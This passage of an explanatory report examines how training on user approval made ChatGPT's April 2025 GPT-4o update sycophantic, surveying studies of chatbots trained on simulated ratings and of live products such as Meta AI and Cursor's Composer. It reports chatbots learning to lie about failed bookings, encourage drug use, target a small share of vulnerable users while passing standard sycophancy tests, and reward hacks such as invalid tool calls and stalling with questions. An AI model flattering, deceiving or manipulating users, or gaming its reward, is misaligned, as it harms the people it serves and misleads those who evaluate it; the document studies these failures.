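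A weak bias can still matter because training amplifies it. In the audit, the useful comparisons for estimating this are those in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately. Raters chose that answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Suppose a model agrees inappropriately in 20% of its answers and these preferences are its only reward. The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived then gives a rough idea of the rate after training, depending on the optimization pressure β:

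| Preferences used as the reward | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 26% | 55% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24% | 42% |
| Community Alignment | 20% | 21% |

The values of β are invented, and a real company would also reward correctness, which would lower these numbers. The calculation assumes that all comparisons in a dataset have the same bias. But it shows that a preference too weak to notice in a handful of ratings could more than double the rate of flattery under strong optimization.

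Ratings could add to the problem even if raters never overrate flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, and a model may still learn that agreement in general earns reward. A reward model that learned this would overrate flattery.

### Volunteers with a button

None of these datasets contains ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which come from users who chose to press a button. Everyone in Cheng's experiments had to give a rating, and Chatbot Arena's voters were using a website made for comparing models. People who choose to press thumbs-up may react differently to flattery.

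Even if users liked flattering and candid answers equally, thumbs ratings could favour flattery. Suppose 1,000 people receive each kind of answer, and in each group 800 like it and 200 dislike it. If 5% of those who dislike their answer press thumbs-down, each kind gets 10 thumbs-down. But suppose 3% of those who like the flattering answer press thumbs-up, compared with 2% of those who like the candid one, perhaps because people want to return a compliment. The flattering answer then gets 24 thumbs-up, or 71% of its ratings, while the candid answer gets 16, or 62%.

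Voluntary ratings could also be biased against flattery if gushing praise irritates people enough to make them press thumbs-down. OpenAI could check for this bias by asking randomly chosen users to rate flattering and candid answers, then comparing their ratings with those from people who pressed a button unasked.

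## Experiments that train models on simulated user approval

Even if people rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings may not learn to flatter, because the result also depends on its other rewards and on how it behaved before. Training a model on approval tests this directly. About six months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The chatbots learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and endorse extreme political views.

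### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Each round of their training had four steps:

1. The chatbot replied to a large batch of opening messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 of these in advance, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice in a run.
2. A second language model read each conversation, imagined itself as the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
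3. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each. They discarded the other 140, much as ChatGPT gets no rating from most of its users.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. The updated chatbot then began the next round.

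The cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization for the fourth step, which suits thumbs ratings because it learns from single answers marked good or bad. A simpler method, fine-tuning only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but worked more slowly and less reliably.

The biggest difference from OpenAI's training is that the basic experiment had no reward for accuracy or safety to counterbalance the ratings. OpenAI combined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with several other signals.

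### What the chatbot learned

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all the conversations, although it sometimes gave bad advice and readily agreed with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme.

In the therapy setting, simulated users described an urge to gamble, drink, steal or hurt someone, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medicine taken from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever", gave advice on avoiding detection and said it was proud of the user for being proactive. ChatGPT also said "I'm proud of you" in its reply about stopping medication, but the phrase is too common to show that the two replies had the same cause.

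The booking setting tested deception. Users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly if it admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of the trip.

In the advice setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying online gambling or skipping medication. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to take the harmful action. When a transplant patient asked about missing a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, the chatbot suggested taking a little break.

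The simulated users who asked political questions were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right. The chatbot inferred their views from their questions and learned to agree strongly, however extreme those views were.

Williams and colleagues got similar results with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. No one seems to have directly replicated the experiments with a model as capable as those of 2026.

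The researchers also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. Training had rewarded only the replies, not the written reasoning. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, according to the notes on a user, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. Only one of 20 replies advised him against taking it.

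### Singling out 2% of users

Few real users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, similar to ChatGPT's memories. These notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

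Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* reports that gameable users received about as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common.

In a run where 10% of users were gameable, the researchers presented the same simulated user to the chatbot twice, with different notes about him. He owned a restaurant, had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because he could barely stay awake. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take a small hit of meth. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his three clean days and suggested exercise or meditation.

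The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived predicts this kind of split. It treats each prompt separately, and notes about the user are part of the prompt. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers and β is 5, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that flattery scores 0.5 less than candour with 98% of users and 0.5 more with the other 2%. Training would cut flattery to 2% for the majority and raise it to 75% for the minority. The overall rate would fall from 20% to about 3.5%, so the model would look much better on average.

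In one follow-up, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called people gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. In another follow-up, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

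The researchers suspect that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, since a model needs only enough examples to learn from. If they are right, ChatGPT's size makes targeting these users easier. One in 10,000 of its 500 million weekly users would be 50,000 people, although only those who rated responses would supply examples.

However, the experiment may have given the minority too much influence. If the researchers picked the best-rated sixteenth from all users together, the 2% could have supplied up to a third of the thumbs-up examples.

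### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's hint changes the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures how much a remark such as "I wrote the poem" changes the chatbot's feedback. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

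| Chatbot | Hints | Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests detected some of the damage from training when every simulated user in the therapy or political conversations rewarded agreement. They detected none in the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, and the chatbot that had learned to give dangerous advice scored better on them than it had before training.

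This limits what OpenAI can expect from the sycophancy tests it promised after the rollback. The tests would probably catch a model that flatters nearly everyone, but they could easily miss one that flatters only certain people, because a fixed prompt from a blank account contains nothing to trigger the flattery. They could also miss bad personal advice if most of the prompts are about facts.

One remedy is to attach information about a user to each test prompt. When a reader suggested this, the researchers guessed that adding the notes on gameable users would make the scores much worse. One of their examples supports the guess. A trained chatbot warned an anonymous user against trying methamphetamine, but recommended it once the notes contained two lines about dependence and trust. The researchers thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly on every user's memories, but expected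 the tests to miss some harmful behaviour. One reason is that the cue can be arbitrary, as the red and blue experiment shows, so testers who invent users may not think to include it.

Another option is to have a language model inspect the chatbot's replies to the kinds of messages it saw in training. This worked fairly well for therapy and politics, where the harm was blatant, but often failed for booking and advice. It also requires access to the training conversations, which outsiders don't have.

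### Attempts to prevent the harm

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety data into each round of training, but this helped little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this approach produced the best scores in the table but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, so a company that relied on those scores would have thought it had fixed the problem.

They then had GPT-4o-mini look for harmful conversations and remove them before each update. They tried several versions, including one that kept the harmful replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped but failed in two ways, and no version worked well everywhere.

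In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtle manipulation. It stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking. It told someone worried about subtitles at a film festival, for example, that reading them can be tiring. Steven Adler had feared that telling a model not to flatter would have a similar result.

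In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers think it may have extrapolated from milder examples. If users consistently rate slightly worse replies above slightly better ones, a model can learn to favor worse replies even when all its examples are acceptable, and then produce replies worse than any of them. Removing every clearly bad reply from ChatGPT's thumbs data might therefore not make the data safe for training.

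The experiments did not test the remedy most relevant to OpenAI, which is to keep a strong reward for accuracy or safety alongside the user ratings and vary the weight on each.

### How realistic the simulated users were

An obvious objection to these experiments is that they involved no real users. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings are unrealistic, since in reality booking tools don't always fail and harmful choices don't reliably lead to good experiences. In three of the four settings, the researchers also used the same Llama model as both the simulated user and the starting point for training the chatbot. The chatbot may therefore have learned to exploit quirks of that model that people don't share.

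"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" argues that simulated feedback need only be realistic for a small minority of users, because the chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the total. It also argues that real people have the relevant weaknesses: they like validation, rate replies before seeing the consequences, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

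The reply is convincing that such users exist. Cheng and colleagues found that real people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side, although those conversations were about personal conflicts, not addiction. The reply is less convincing about the size of the effect, because the simulated users rated every conversation consistently on a ten-point scale, while real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are rare and noisy. A model might not learn a weak pattern from such ratings, or other rewards might outweigh it.

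The experiment therefore shows that training on approval alone can make a safety-trained model encourage drug use, but not how much approval this takes when other rewards discourage it.

### Rewarding empathy without any users

A company can also reward approval without collecting ratings. Many developers have a language model grade answers against a written rubric and use the grade as a reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for pleasant qualities can make a model sycophantic. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then followed instructions that never mentioned sycophancy to write two rubrics for each value, one rewarding it and one rewarding its opposite.

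Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. In the social harmony rubric, the grader's instructions were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers trained a separate copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric for 1,000 steps and tested it on messages that invited undue agreement. Models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Training on a neutral rubric gave 37.9%. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The average difference rose from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and was still growing when training ended.

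This effect is small, given that some rubrics openly rewarded agreement and the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects. But the consistency across pairs suggests that a team could make a model somewhat more sycophantic by asking a grader to reward kindness, even if it never used thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's other rewards could have contributed to the April update's sycophancy in this way, but the company has not published its grading rubrics.

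### What a user profile changes

OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect across 14 models from several companies, including GPT-4o. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw undue agreement, each in the voice of an invented person. Each model answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person placed just before the message, as a memory feature might do. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average.

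Every model got worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so extra text alone did not cause the decline. Adding a long conversation about science and mathematics after the correct profile reduced the effect to 2.4 points. Long conversations containing personal details raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points even without a profile.

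The models also adapted to the user's attitude. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of answers to people who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of answers to people who seemed open to it.

These results make OpenAI's remark about memory more plausible. The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that combining memory with training on user ratings adds a further risk, because memories can help a model recognise which users will reward flattery. It is unknown whether this happened in April. The profiles were synthetic and closely matched to the messages, whereas ChatGPT's real memories are often sparse or irrelevant.

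### Training for warmth

OpenAI said the April update was meant to make ChatGPT's personality more intuitive. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that a change of personality can itself make a model less accurate. They tested five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content, then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies without any scoring by users or a reward model.

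The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. On questions without a stated belief, sadness had the largest effect of any emotion.

Three of the models were also fine-tuned on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone, and mostly remained about as accurate as before. Fine-tuning itself therefore probably did not cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. A company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

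Telling models to be warm in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the April rollback as a real example of the same trade-off, but their experiment cannot show that warmth caused ChatGPT's sycophancy. It does suggest a possible cause other than thumbs ratings. If OpenAI used warmer examples to improve ChatGPT's personality, those examples could have made it more likely to accept users' false beliefs.

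### Sycophancy before preference training

If examples alone can make a model sycophantic, much of its sycophancy may arise before any training on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

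After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions 72% of the time as a base model, 85% after fine-tuning and 92% after preference training. OLMo 3's biggest late increase in agreement with opinions, from 82% to 94%, came during a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Soubki and colleagues similarly found that a reward for correctness can teach a model to defer to users.

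These findings weaken the common assumption that sycophancy comes mainly from human preferences. They are weaker evidence about the April update, because the three models learned from stored comparisons between answers and not from repeated rounds of ratings by their own users. Yang and colleagues also studied where a model's sycophancy comes from in general, not why it might suddenly increase, as it did in April. Their results fit the complaints about GG, the version OpenAI restored, because removing a thumbs signal from a model's training would leave whatever sycophancy it had learned from examples.

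## Other products trained on their users' reactions

OpenAI could have resolved much of the uncertainty about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by retraining GPT-4o without them, but it published no such test. The closest equivalent is a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three versions of Meta AI, the company's assistant, that differed only in how strongly the reward favoured replies that users would like, then tested all three with real users.

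### Hearts as a reward

Meta AI users can hold a finger down on a reply to leave a heart, and they do so on about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to return visits. When the share of first-day replies that a new user hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and someone who already likes the product may both leave hearts and come back.

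Meta trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received hearts, to predict the chance that a reply would get one. Like the thumbs model that Lambert thinks OpenAI built, it had to learn from single answers instead of pairs. To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the answer people preferred than a model trained on the full pairs. But the test was too easy, because the remaining answer was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one, whatever the question. Real users may give hearts more readily to a birthday poem than to tax advice.

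Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. However, the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The researchers added a reward for users' hearts to two existing rewards, one for helpfulness as judged by paid annotators and one for safety. In every version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test.

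| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer the baseline's about 52% of the time.

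Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means about 280 more per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. Meta calculated it as if each prompt were independent, but the true interval would be wider if a few users gave hearts to every reply. The moderate version's gain is therefore shaky, and much less certain than the aggressive version's.

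### More cheerful and quicker to say goodbye

The versions trained for hearts wrote replies about as long as before, but more cheerful and with more exclamation marks. When a user said their day was going badly, both the baseline and the moderate version offered to listen. The baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while the moderate version ended by saying that tough times are temporary and listing places to get help.

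The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance. As a remedy, they suggested but did not test rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was leaving, but not in the middle of a conversation.

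### How far the comparison with GPT-4o goes

Meta and OpenAI both added a reward for user approval to a model that already had other rewards, and the users who tried the results seemed to like them. The subject matter was also similar. Meta's largest gains came in emotional conversations, and OpenAI admitted that it had not made the use of its model for deeply personal advice a primary focus.

Meta's experiment gives much better evidence of cause than OpenAI's update, because Han and colleagues changed a single weight, whereas OpenAI changed its use of feedback, memory and data together. Dilution of the other rewards might explain some of the lost helpfulness, but it probably does not explain the goodbyes, which became almost four times as common and which the heart model was known to score highly. Even in the aggressive version, hearts made up less than a quarter of the total weight (0.3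 out of 1.3).

However, Han and colleagues did not test whether the heart-trained versions were more sycophantic, for example by endorsing more false beliefs or praising more bad plans. Cheerful goodbyes are not examples of either. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth made models more likely to accept false beliefs, so the same may have happened here. But the lower helpfulness scores could also come from replies that ended the conversation too soon.

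The warning signs also differed. Meta's helpfulness scores fell visibly as the weight on hearts rose, while OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. Either the April update's flattery did not harm the qualities OpenAI was testing, or the thumbs signal had a subtler effect than Meta's hearts.

Meta's versions cut conversations short, while a member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team complained that HH was too inclined to keep them going.

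### Why the choice of signal matters

Whether a chatbot learns to end conversations or prolong them depends partly on which user reactions its developers train it on. Two years before Meta's experiment, the company behind Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, used almost the opposite signal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply as engaging if the user wrote back. They also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether users asked for a different reply.

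A reward model trained on such labels then chose the best of several candidate replies. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised new-user retention by more than 30%. The method had no separate reward for accuracy or safety, and the researchers called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. Under the simplest of these labels, a reply counts as a failure if the user doesn't answer it, even if it is a goodbye or useful advice that the user leaves to act on.

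Other things that go with long conversations are more worrying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance may not have caused the extra length, since people settling in for a long talk may be more likely to bring it up. But a reward model learns from correlations, so it could score romantic replies highly either way.

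A different group at Meta tried several of these signals and decided not to train on them directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was engagement, so they had no objection in principle to rewarding whatever people liked. Their objection was that reactions were a poor guide to the quality of a reply:

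- Users tended to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and press it on the final answer, which made the reward model undervalue asking.
- They often pressed it at the end of a conversation, among the thank-yous and good-nights.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could score a reply by recognising the type of request.
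- The reward model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The difference between types of request is an example of the birthday-poem problem in a live product. Nie and colleagues write that the bias towards endings reproduces the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. This is a loose use of "sycophancy", because wishing someone a good night is ordinary politeness. Still, engineers at a rival company found a bias in their own thumbs data similar to the one OpenAI had described. They eventually used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help choose examples for fine-tuning, and took their main reward from trained annotators.

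That reward could fail too, because a reward model's score could stop predicting the behaviour it stood for. One reward model scored the replies of version 12, released in November 2024, higher than those of its predecessor 70.7% of the time. But in a week-long A/B test, the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%, and the measure of how regularly people used the product barely changed, which was enough to reveal the problem. With Meta AI's heart model, the score and the real hearts rose together but helpfulness fell, and an A/B test that counted only hearts would have missed that drop.

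Nie and colleagues concluded that a new version's win rate according to the reward model should stay below 65%. Their results give this rule little support, since version 14 reached 68.1% and was one of their most successful. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, gave version 12's replies the higher score only 43.7% of the time, which may have been a better warning.

They also found that a style can spread even when it isn't rewarded. When they hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model's tendency to copy the style of the conversation so far. If effusive praise spreads in the same way, correcting the reward alone would not remove it.

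### A coding model retrained every five hours

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, uses live feedback to train its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes retraining the model on users' behaviour as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline.

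Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so training on real people avoids errors that simulated users would introduce. Cursor reported, without margins of error, that in an A/B test Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

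Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. One involved tool calls, which are requests the model makes to other programs to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

The other exploit was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start writing, and its rate of edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function,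 but did not describe the change. By contrast, the reward models that Nie and colleagues trained on thumbs-up reactions undervalued clarifying questions.

Before Composer, Cursor had used a similar method on Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If people typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with a fifth fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate alone would not have shown this, because a model could also raise it by offering only the most obvious suggestions.

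### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, and each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report.

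The argument depends largely on the reward capturing what users want, and both of Composer's tricks worked because it did not. Cursor's account does not credit users with exposing either trick, and the company's monitoring caught the excess of questions. Users' dissatisfaction may have helped, but someone still had to look at a measure other than the reward.

The April update is a harder case for Cursor's claim, because the people in OpenAI's A/B test liked the faulty model. Their approval could not serve as a bug report, and OpenAI treated it as a reason to launch. Real users did expose the problem within days, but through public complaints from people who found the flattery absurd or alarming. Cursor's claim is therefore most plausible where a fault interferes with what the user is trying to do.

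### What users can check

Programmers can often check code by running and testing it, and they can delete it if it fails. Cursor can see whether they keep an edit. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggestion, which is enough time to discover that a program crashes but not to discover a security hole that somebody exploits a year later.

Training a model to pass quick checks can make its mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small coding model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how people check code in a hurry. Students experienced in programming then had ten minutes to judge each answer and could run the code. They approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before this training. The wrong programs had become harder to read, and some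 passed every test the students wrote.

People found answers even harder to check when they were arguments. Wen and colleagues also gave people three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage, which they could consult. After the model was trained with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, people approved 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by making up evidence, but hardly any better at answering the questions. The study used small models and tight time limits, but someone who presses thumbs-up on a ChatGPT answer may spend far less than three minutes on it.

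Users often cannot check what a chatbot tells them about their personal lives. Somebody who asks whether their partner is manipulative cannot look up the answer, and somebody who leaves on ChatGPT's advice will never find out what would have happened if they had stayed. Sharma and colleagues looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of such distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. When the risk was to beliefs, it was most often to beliefs about what another person was thinking or feeling.

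Users gave these risky conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Selecting the replies this model scored highest left the share of risky answers roughly unchanged on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit them. A broader reward may therefore cancel the bias in raw thumbs ratings without creating a preference for safer answers.

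ChatGPT users rate both answers they can check and answers they can't. A thumbs-up on code is some evidence that the code works, while a thumbs-up on advice about a marriage may show only that the user liked hearing it. A company that wanted to keep using these ratings could give more weight to those on answers people can check, but it would then need some other way to judge personal advice.

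## What happened after the rollback

The rollback returned ChatGPT users to GG, the late-March version of GPT-4o, which was apparently sycophantic too. GPT-4o remained the default model until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about a hundred days after the rollback.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's staff then had to speed up their work on the sycophancy tests the company had lacked in April. Some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI didn't already have such tests, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

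### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users hated it. They called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. On 8 August, the day after GPT-5 launched, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, according to press reports cited in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. It returned as an option for paying customers.

In April, vocal users had complained about flattery that people in the A/B test liked, but now the complaints were about its absence. Neither group of complainers was a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, and a company that simply followed the loudest complaints would have gone back and forth. Restoring GPT-4o as an option also let the people who most liked being validated return to it, and some of them may have been the people it suited least.

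In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers got a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and Altman said adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI had updated its default model on 3 October to handle distress better, but did not publish its safety tests of that update until 27 October, so outsiders had little to check Altman's statement against when he made it.

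OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026. Admirers who had pushed for the option to use it lost that option, and researchers could no longer test the model in the product where people had used it.

### How much less GPT-5 flattered people

The most widely repeated figures come from OpenAI. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These results date from August 2025 but still circulate as news. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending"), a Hungarian article of October 2026 based on a story in Digital Trends, repeats them, with no newer measurements, in a report that ChatGPT will soon stop being a yes-man.

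The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept after rolling back the April update was still sycophantic in 14.5% of the test replies. The test prompts targeted sycophancy, so this isn't the rate in everyday use, but it does suggest how much of the problem the rollback left unfixed.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a Princeton-led study, provides an independent check. In its 56 conversations, the language model Kimi K2 played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. For the tests on the ordinary chat page, research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand. They graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

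On the chat page, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. GPT-5 was still more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. Its sycophancy score averaged nearly one per reply, which the researchers describe as about one sycophantic act per reply. But the score is weighted by strength, so the same average could also come from one strongly sycophantic reply in every three.

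GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o suggested it most often at the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is safer because a user who is still elaborating a delusion after 20 turns needs help more than one who has just mentioned it.

The study is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and connection, and the human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). Its main results held whichever grader the researchers used. They ran the chat-page tests in temporary chats, which excluded the effect of memory, one of the causes OpenAI suspected in April. They found that testing through the API, as most researchers do, would have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o behaved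 almost twice as badly as it did on the chat page, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better than it did there.

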